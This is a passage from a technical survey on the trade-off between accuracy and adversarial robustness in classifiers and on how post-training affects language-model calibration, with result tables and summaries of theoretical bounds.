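Papers in this field often rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which in effect assumes that an attacker alters half of all inputs. A method can rank first on this average without beating every other method on both measures. On CIFAR-100, RAAT had a higher average than all nine earlier methods in one comparison, but it beat only three of them on both measures. Of the other six, three had higher clean accuracy and three had higher robust accuracy.

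A similar comparison on CIFAR-10 covers twelve methods in one small architecture, PreActResNet-18. Only four of the twelve are not beaten on both scores by some other method:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMA (2020) | 85.50 | 37.20 |
| KD+SWA (2021) | 84.06 | 49.82 |
| Adversarial training with averaged weights | 83.50 | 49.89 |
| RAAT, strongest version (2026) | 82.76 | 51.65 |

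Clean accuracy falls by 0.11 points for each point of robust accuracy gained from MMA to KD+SWA, and by 0.71 from KD+SWA to RAAT. The scores come from several papers with different recipes, so the exact rates mean little. But even among the best methods, higher robust accuracy comes with lower clean accuracy, and the loss per robust point grows as robustness increases, as it did in the original TRADES sweep.

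## Calibration before and after post-training, at several model sizes

Developers often release a language model in two versions of the same size, a base model and one post-trained to be an assistant. Comparing the two holds architecture and size fixed, although post-training changes many things at once. The post-trained version is usually much worse calibrated. But in some families, larger post-trained models are better calibrated than smaller ones, so calibration and accuracy can rise together across sizes even though post-training harms calibration at each size.

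### Seven pairs of models

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested seven such pairs from Google's Gemma-3 family and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options instead of four. The last column adds the post-trained model's ECE to its accuracy, expressed as a fraction.

| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | ECE, base | Accuracy, post-trained (%) | ECE, post-trained | Accuracy + ECE, post-trained |
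|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 | 0.07 | 14.2 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 0.02 | 29.8 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 0.02 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 0.04 | 47.8 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 0.06 | 28.1 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 0.04 | 32.8 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 0.06 | 43.1 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

ECE rose after post-training in every pair, by 0.27 to 0.62. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, it went from 0.04 to 0.48. But across the four post-trained Gemma-3 models, ECE falls from 0.66 to 0.48 as accuracy rises from 14.2% to 47.8%. The post-trained Qwen2.5 models don't follow this trend, since the smallest has the lowest ECE.

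### Why ECE falls as the Gemma-3 models grow

If a model is overconfident in every one of the confidence groups that ECE uses, confidence exceeds accuracy in each of them, so the absolute value signs in the formula can go:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)=\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}$$

Adding accuracy to ECE then gives the model's mean confidence. If the model is underconfident in some groups, the sum overstates mean confidence, because those gaps raise ECE but lower the value of mean confidence minus accuracy. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that ECE is never less than this value.

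The last column of the table therefore implies that the post-trained Gemma-3 models have a mean confidence of about 0.94 at 4B, 0.93 at 12B and 0.96 at 27B. From 4B to 27B, accuracy rose by 18 points and ECE fell by 16, while confidence hardly changed. The larger models have a lower ECE because they are right more often, not because they judge their confidence better.

This is an inference from the table, since Hu and colleagues plot mean confidence for a different test, GPQA's graduate-level science questions. They found that post-training raised mean confidence on GPQA from around 40% to over 90%. Adding accuracy to ECE on GPQA gives 0.93, 0.93 and 0.95 for the same three models, which agrees with their plot.

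The same calculation explains the Qwen2.5 results. Implied confidence rose with size, from 0.61 at 1.5B to 0.80 at 3B and 0.88 at 7B. Between 1.5B and 3B, confidence rose far more than accuracy, so ECE went up. Between 3B and 7B, the two rose by similar amounts, so ECE barely changed. Gemma-3's confidence also started low enough to rise between 1B and 4B, which is why ECE fell by only 0.02 although accuracy doubled.

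Confidence can't exceed 1, so the ECE of a model that is overconfident throughout can't exceed 1 minus its accuracy. The three larger post-trained Gemma-3 models reach about nine tenths of that limit. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew the same limit on plots of calibration error against accuracy, and found little relation between the two among overconfident models beyond what the limit imposes.

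Shen observed this pattern directly by asking eleven post-trained models to state their confidence as a number. The median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, whatever its size. These are the Gemma 3 results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Size | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.5 | 0.687 | 0.94 | 0.516 |
| 4B | 72.6 | 0.224 | 0.95 | 0.544 |
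| 12B | 89.2 | 0.068 | 0.96 | 0.509 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The 12B model's ECE is a tenth of the 1B model's, but its confidence is no more useful for telling which answers are wrong. (Qwen2.5 did improve a little in this respect, from 0.522 at half a billion parameters to 0.655 at 14 billion.)

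*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) held accuracy constant by comparing three models of different sizes on only the 1,436 MMLU-Pro questions where they agreed. All three had an accuracy of 54% on these questions, and the Brier score got worse with each increase in size. The comparison covers only three models, and questions on which they all agree tend to be very easy or very hard, but the result fits the view that the improvement with scale comes from accuracy.

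### Image classifiers and base language models

Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are better calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that their larger image classifiers were worse calibrated than their smaller ones, but in 2021 Minderer and colleagues reported that some newer classifiers were well calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minderer's group and a later group found that accuracy and calibration correlate mainly among high-performing models, and that the correlation does not carry over from one dataset to another.

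Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between image classifiers and language models to how they are trained. Engineers judge image classifiers by their error rate and often keep training after the loss on test images starts to rise, which makes the networks overconfident. Developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises.

A low ECE in a small network can also be uninformative. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) found the lowest ECE in the smallest networks of two families. In one family, the smallest network was unsure about nearly everything and often wrong, so its average confidence happened to match its accuracy. A mid-sized network in the same family was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 71.8%.

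Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger base language models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such improvement on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. But reasoning step by step made base models underconfident in mathematics, because their most common answer was usually right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

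Their explanation is based on the pretraining loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60%. Shifting some probability away from its top answers would lower the loss, and a well-trained model shouldn't have such an easy improvement left. Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of this argument and leave others as conjecture.

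The argument also suggests which stages of post-training harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, further trained on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization), was much more miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one model lineage, but it separates two stages that the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 comparisons combine.

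*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds slower improvement. It compares the randomness of a base model's own text with the model's prediction error on real text. At the measured rate of improvement, cutting the mismatch between the two tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report documented that post-training with human feedback changed the model's calibration. Few developers have reported calibration since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine models, from Llama 3 in 2024 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and found no calibration results in any of them.

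### What improves when calibration gets worse

On MMLU-Pro, post-training often harmed accuracy as well as calibration. Accuracy fell in four of the seven pairs, including Gemma-3 at 12B (by 2.5 points) and at 27B (by 1.6). Those models show no trade-off between the two on this test, since both got worse.

Post-training made these models better at following instructions. Hu and colleagues measured this with IFEval, which automatically checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, such as writing at least 400 words. The score rose from 19.4% to 77.1% at 12B and from 20.3% to 80.6% at 27B. Accuracy on difficult competition mathematics also rose, from 16.3% to 55.8% at 12B and from 24.9% to 63.1% at 27B. In these two models, the trade-off is between calibration on a knowledge test and performance on other tasks, especially instruction-following.

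On other tests, accuracy and calibration do trade off. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, post-training raised the 12B model's accuracy from 54.3% to 63.3% and its ECE from 0.02 to 0.33. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same on the original MMLU in all six of their pairs:

| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | ECE, base | Accuracy, post-trained (%) | ECE, post-trained |
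|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 0.066 | 69.1 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 0.057 | 79.3 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 0.043 | 73.0 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 0.040 | 83.2 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 0.062 | 58.1 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 0.103 | 74.5 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised accuracy but worsened calibration in all six pairs. The loss of calibration was large enough to worsen the Brier score in every pair, despite the gains in accuracy. Among the post-trained models, the larger one in each family was both more accurate and better calibrated. Both patterns therefore hold in the same set of models, though with only two sizes per family.

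Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated ECE from the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one, so adding accuracy to ECE does not give mean confidence. The four probabilities add up to 1, so their average is always 0.25, which is also the fraction of options that are correct. Overconfidence in the chosen option is therefore always offset by underconfidence in the others.

Most of the harm to calibration comes from training, and a smaller part comes from the chat format. Post-training raised ECE by 0.13 on average without the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and adding the markers raised it by another 0.03. Models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user.

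### Blending the weights of the two models

Hu and colleagues also looked at what lies between a base model and its post-trained version. The two have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and one can mix them:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{post-trained}}$$

A λ of 0 gives the base model and a λ of 1 gives the post-trained one. Blending them requires no further training. For their main results, Hu and colleagues blended the two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line, which gave almost the same outcome. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B. ToxiGen tests for toxic output, and a higher score means a safer model.

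| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | Accuracy + ECE | IFEval (%) | ToxiGen safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 0.45 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 26.6 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 0.66 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.311 | 0.75 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.395 | 0.82 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 0.84 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 0.93 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

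Each gain in instruction-following (IFEval) in the table comes with a higher ECE, which means worse calibration. Hu and colleagues set out to trace this trade-off between alignment and calibration. MMLU-Pro accuracy, by contrast, rises by 1.9 points up to λ = 0.4 and then falls. Only the blends up to that point are on the frontier of accuracy and calibration, because more post-training beyond it makes both worse.

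The post-trained model is well inside that frontier. At both 12B and 27B, all nine blends that Hu and colleagues tested beat the post-trained model on both accuracy and ECE, so their result doesn't depend on picking one favorable value of λ. A developer could therefore have had better calibration at either size without losing accuracy on MMLU-Pro. In Gemma-3, the largest accuracy gain over the post-trained model rose from 0.9 points at 4B to more than 4 at 12B and 27B. In Qwen2.5, it fell from 5.1 points at 3B to 2.8 at 7B.

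In the full results, which also cover Llama-3.1-8B, no blend of any model matched its post-trained parent on IFEval. The loss can be small. At λ = 0.9, the Gemma-3-27B blend scored 77.6% on IFEval, compared with 80.6% for its parent, and was more accurate and better calibrated than its parent on all three calibration tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same λ reduced the IFEval score from 73.0% to 39.2%.

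Safety can fall sharply as well. At λ = 0.9, Gemma-3-12B scores almost as high as the post-trained model on following instructions, but 28 points lower on ToxiGen. Qwen2.5-7B lost 25 points. All nine Qwen2.5-7B blends scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen (57.8% to 59.3%, against 60.3%), although Hu and colleagues maintain that no blend is less safe than the base model, which is already public. A blend that does better on both accuracy and calibration may still involve a trade-off when a third or fourth measure is included.

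### Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards

To improve reasoning, developers commonly let a model attempt problems and reward it with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked the model to state its confidence before and after training:

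| Test | Accuracy, before → after (%) | ECE, before → after | Accuracy + ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Average of six other datasets | 53.3 → 53.9 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 |

The sums imply that the trained model reported near-certainty almost everywhere. ECE improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points, and worsened on the other datasets because accuracy stayed about the same. The same change in confidence can therefore improve or worsen measured calibration, depending on the test.

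The base model's ECE of 0.53 is not directly comparable with the 0.06 that Hu and colleagues measured for the same model, because the tests and the measures of confidence differ. Damani and colleagues used the confidence the model states in words, while Hu and colleagues used the probabilities it gives to the answer options, which pretraining tends to calibrate.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of training to Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. Across five sets of math problems, average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, and the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372. Adding accuracy and ECE suggests that average confidence rose from about 0.90 to 0.95, so ECE fell because accuracy rose faster. Confidence had little room to rise because it started so high.

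Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the training increases overconfidence. Part of their evidence is another measure, which covers only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when they used the probabilities of the generated text instead of stated confidence. By their formula, this measure cannot exceed ECE, which was 0.248 after training, so they probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. If so, those groups became more overconfident while the model as a whole became better calibrated. Both measures fell when they used stated confidence.

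Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a better-informed teacher, can have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the same model as the teacher and showed it extra information, such as a worked solution. The student learned to sound as certain as the teacher without having seen the solution. On science questions, one version of this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and its mean confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%, while ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.486. The reported mean confidence also provides a check on the arithmetic used above. Confidence minus accuracy is 0.587 before training, exactly equal to ECE, and 0.481 after it, slightly below ECE.

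### Rewards for well-judged confidence

Damani and colleagues then added a penalty for misplaced confidence. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is q = p, which gives a reward of p². This reward increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The first term is essential because, with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

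In principle, then, this reward need not reduce accuracy, and in practice any loss was small. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward, and ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On the six other datasets, accuracy was 2.3 points higher, and ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the two rewards gave accuracies within 0.2 points of each other, and ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26. A variant first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis was the best calibrated on unfamiliar datasets, but it was 8.7 points less accurate there than the ordinary model.

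Ma and colleagues argue that such combined rewards do reduce accuracy. When they used the same reward on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, was 32.8% instead of 40.0%. But AIME sets have only 30 problems, and the combined reward gave higher accuracy on three of the other four sets. Averaged over all five, accuracy was 0.9 points lower, while ECE fell from 0.372 to 0.139.

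They also offer a proof that, in an overconfident model, the training step that most improves accuracy makes calibration worse. It assumes that confidence is higher on correct answers, so rewarding correct answers also raises confidence. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed in the calibration loss, although the step raises accuracy too. If both rise, the gap between them widens only when confidence rises faster. In their experiment, stated confidence rose more slowly than accuracy.

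Their alternative rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, and each reward affects only its own part of the text. The confidence target combines whether that answer was correct with the model's success rate across its attempts at the problem. Average accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as after ordinary training that didn't ask for confidence (60.4%), and ECE was 0.128. When both parts shared one reward, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled.

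Zhang and colleagues made a similar change to distillation, replacing the teacher's near-certain confidence with the student's own success rate and leaving the rest of the training material unchanged. Confidence came much closer to accuracy in all eight comparisons, and accuracy never fell by more than about 0.4 points. The results of both methods suggest that much of the conflict comes from training answers and confidence with the same signal.

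### Adjusting confidence after training

A classifier can become more robust only by answering some inputs differently, but it can become better calibrated by changing only its stated confidence. Ren and colleagues did this with temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number. Shen proves that this method can't calibrate a model whose confidence is always above one half and whose accuracy is below it, because scaling never moves a confidence across one half. The post-trained Gemma 3 1B is close to this case, and its ECE on ARC-Challenge fell only from 0.687 to 0.262 after scaling.

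Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all confidences up or down. Fitted on 200 questions with known answers, it reduced the same model's ECE to 0.030 without changing its accuracy of 25.5%. It also leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so the model's confidence was still almost no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The best adjustment also depends on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

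## Theorems on whether robustness must cost accuracy

Experiments at a fixed model size measure how much clean accuracy current training methods lose in exchange for robustness, but an untried method might lose less. A theorem can establish how much even the best possible method must lose, though only for data that meet its assumptions. Some theorems describe data on which no classifier of any size is both accurate and robust. Others describe data on which such a classifier exists, but there is too little training data to find it or the model is too simple to represent it.

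### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved an impossibility result for a simple artificial distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of any one weak feature matches it only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier can't exceed 95% clean accuracy here without using the weak features.

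An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves each one's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still right 95% of the time.

### A bound for every classifier

The conflict extends beyond these two classifiers. In any input, the strong feature points to one class, and the weak features together point to either the same class or the other one. For any classifier, let s be the probability that it chooses the opposite class when they agree, and let t be the probability that it chooses the strong feature's class when they disagree.

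Without an attack, the weak features always point to the right class. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, so

$$\text{clean error}=ps+(1-p)t$$

Under the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class. With probability p the strong feature is right and disagrees with them, and the classifier is right with probability t. Otherwise both point the wrong way, and it is right with probability s. A cleverer attack might do more damage, so

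$$\text{robust accuracy}\le pt+(1-p)s$$

Suppose that clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, which means that ps + (1 − p)t is at most δ. Multiplying by p/(1 − p) gives

$$\frac{p^2}{1-p}\,s+pt\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side is therefore at least as large as the limit on robust accuracy, and

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

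With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works or how it was trained. So a larger network, more data or more computation can bring a model up to this limit but not past it.

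A model's clean and robust accuracy still depend on how it is trained. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p on both. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η on average to the score for the right class, but lets the attacker subtract ε. When ε is 2η, adversarial training sets that weight to zero.

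"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports the same behaviour in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. When ordinary training was restricted to the most predictive pixels, adding weaker ones raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

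The bound also requires an attacker strong enough to reverse the weak features. If ε were η/2, the averaging classifier would still be right 93% of the time under the same kind of attack, and its accuracy both with and without the attack would approach 100% as more weak features were added.

### Strips as narrow as the attack

Zhang and colleagues motivated TRADES with an even simpler example. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into strips of width ε that are alternately labeled negative and positive.

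| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every strip its correct label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Every input lies within ε of a strip with the opposite label, so an attacker can always change the prediction of a classifier that labels every strip correctly. The constant classifier is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its prediction. As the weight on the robustness term in TRADES rises, the solution moves from the accurate classifier to the constant one.

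No classifier has a robust error below one half on this distribution. Each input can be paired with the one exactly ε further along, which has the opposite label. An attacker can move either input to the midpoint, and a classifier that was robust on both would have to give the midpoint two different labels.

In this example, an attack changes the correct answer as well as the classifier's answer. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls changes that alter the true class relevant and other changes irrelevant. The attack on the weak features is nearly relevant too. It makes those features look just like the other class's, and for an unattacked input with the same values, the other class would almost always be correct. Even so, only the original label counts as correct when measuring robust accuracy.

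Shifting each pixel of a photograph by a few brightness levels doesn't change what a person sees in it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) infer in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs, namely a human. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore. If that is right, human vision shows that accuracy and robustness can both be high, but not that both can be perfect.

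### Classes that lie far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proved that accuracy and robustness do not conflict if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier picks the class with the nearest possible member. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. The classifier therefore has perfect clean accuracy, and perfect robust accuracy for any ε below r.

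They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets. The theorem requires these distances to exceed 2ε.

| Dataset | 2ε for the usual attack | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.812 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.220 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.110 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.180 |

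The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of 73,257 images that were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. The ImageNet subset had a similar handful of such images. All the distances in the table exceed 2ε, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They also point out that the classes in the weak-features distribution overlap, so it doesn't meet their condition.

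The measurements are weaker evidence than the theorem because they cover only the images people collected. If someone drew 50,000 examples from the weak-features distribution with d = 10,000, any two of them would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far above the 0.12 that the test requires. The sample would pass, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new examples from that distribution. With thousands of features, almost any collection of noisy examples looks well separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect scores on the underlying distribution, but they consider close pairs rare enough to ignore.

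Their experiments show more about what goes wrong in practice. Robust networks fit their training data well but generalize poorly. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell from 93.5% on training images to 43.5% on test images. Its clean accuracy fell from 99.8% to 83.5%, while an ordinary network's fell only from 100% to 93.8%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped robust networks generalize. On SVHN, it raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

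For regression with noisy targets, *Does Order Matter* (2026) proves that a model must have higher robust error on new data than on its training data if its output changes slowly with its input and it fits the training targets more closely than the noise justifies.

### How much more data robustness can require

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a distribution on which one training example is enough for accuracy but not for robustness. The two classes are clouds of points centred on θ and −θ. Each of the d coordinates of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

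A simple way to learn from n examples is to multiply each by its label and average them. The result, w, equals θ plus noise of about σ/√n in each coordinate, and the classifier answers with the sign of w·x. The true signal contributes about d to this sum. An attacker who may change each coordinate by ε can subtract ε times the total size of w's coordinates, or roughly

$$\varepsilon d\left(1+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

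With one example, clean error is already at most 1%, but the term σ/√n is large and the attacker can overwhelm the signal. To prevent this, n must grow in proportion to ε²σ², or ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half.

For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, √d is about 55, and for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so these numbers show only how the requirement grows with d. If ε is not too large, enough data brings both error rates down to 1% or less, so the distribution allows high scores on both.

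The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of model. In a second distribution, every feature is +1 or −1, and linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a model that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any small alteration, so one example is again enough. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or white, and adding such a rounding step sharply reduced the data networks needed to be robust on it. This helps explain why making networks robust reduces their accuracy so little on MNIST.

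### A robust rule that the data don't reveal

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* contains a more extreme result, which Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, call "No Free Robustness". For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of problems with three properties:

- A classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists.
- A simple learning method always reaches 100% clean accuracy.
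- Every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the family.

Each input has d − 1 large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A hidden rule assigns a label to every pattern of large features, and the tiny feature is that label multiplied by a very small number. The sign of the tiny feature therefore always gives the correct label. But an attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to apply the hidden rule to the large features.

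The rule could be any function at all, so the label of one pattern reveals nothing about the label of another. A learner can know the answer only for patterns that appeared in training, and must guess on the rest. At most n of the 2^(d−1) patterns can appear, which gives

$$\text{average robust accuracy}\le\frac12+\frac{n}{2^d}$$

For 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction uses d = 23, which gives about 4.2 million patterns and a limit of 50.6%.

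The theorem fixes the amount of data first and then builds a problem too large for it. If d stayed at 23, 20 million examples would reveal over 99% of the patterns, and both scores could come close to 100%. Prach and Lampert also prove that some finite amount of data is always enough when inputs are bounded and some classifier is robust under the ℓ∞ distance. But for inputs the size of CIFAR-10's and the usual ε, their proof requires a number of examples that is nearly 3,800 digits long.

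They found some signs of the same structure in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 independent directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. Removing the first 512 directions left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. The last 1,024 directions contain 0.02% of the variation, too little for a robust classifier to use, but an ordinary network reached 39% accuracy with them, compared with 10% for guessing. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint features that help accuracy but can't help robustness. These results don't show that the remaining features follow a rule as hard to learn as the one in the theorem.

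### Correct extra examples that increase clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues show that limited data can cause a trade-off even when every altered training example is labeled correctly. They study linear regression without noise, where the true function makes no errors on clean or altered inputs. Here is a version of their example with specific numbers.

Suppose the true function is 4x₁ + 0x₂ + 4x₃ and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 4. Many sets of weights fit it, and the usual rule is to choose the smallest, (0, 0, 4). If robust training adds the altered input (1, 1, 0), whose target is also 4, the first two weights must add up to 4, and the smallest choice becomes (2, 2, 4). The first weight is now closer to its true value of 4, but the second, which was correct at 0, is now wrong.

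If x₂ varies much more than x₁ in the population, the mistake in the second weight matters more. With average squared values of 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, clean error rises from 16 to 44. It rises even though the extra example was correct, because the preference for small weights spread the correction over both features.

Raghunathan and colleagues propose robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra unlabelled inputs and robust training then uses them alongside the original data. In the example, the unlabelled inputs show that x₂ varies more, and the method would choose first and second weights of about 3.64 and 0.36, for a clean error of only 1.5. They prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the method's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

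In real networks, the method reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. The same images raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two networks fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Training for robustness to rotations and shifts of the image slightly improved clean accuracy even without the extra images.

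They also found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which adversarial training helped on small datasets and hurt on large ones. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theorem by Min and colleagues that suggests both findings could be right. In that theorem, when the attacker is weak, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with more data and then disappears.

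### Robustness and the worst case for learning

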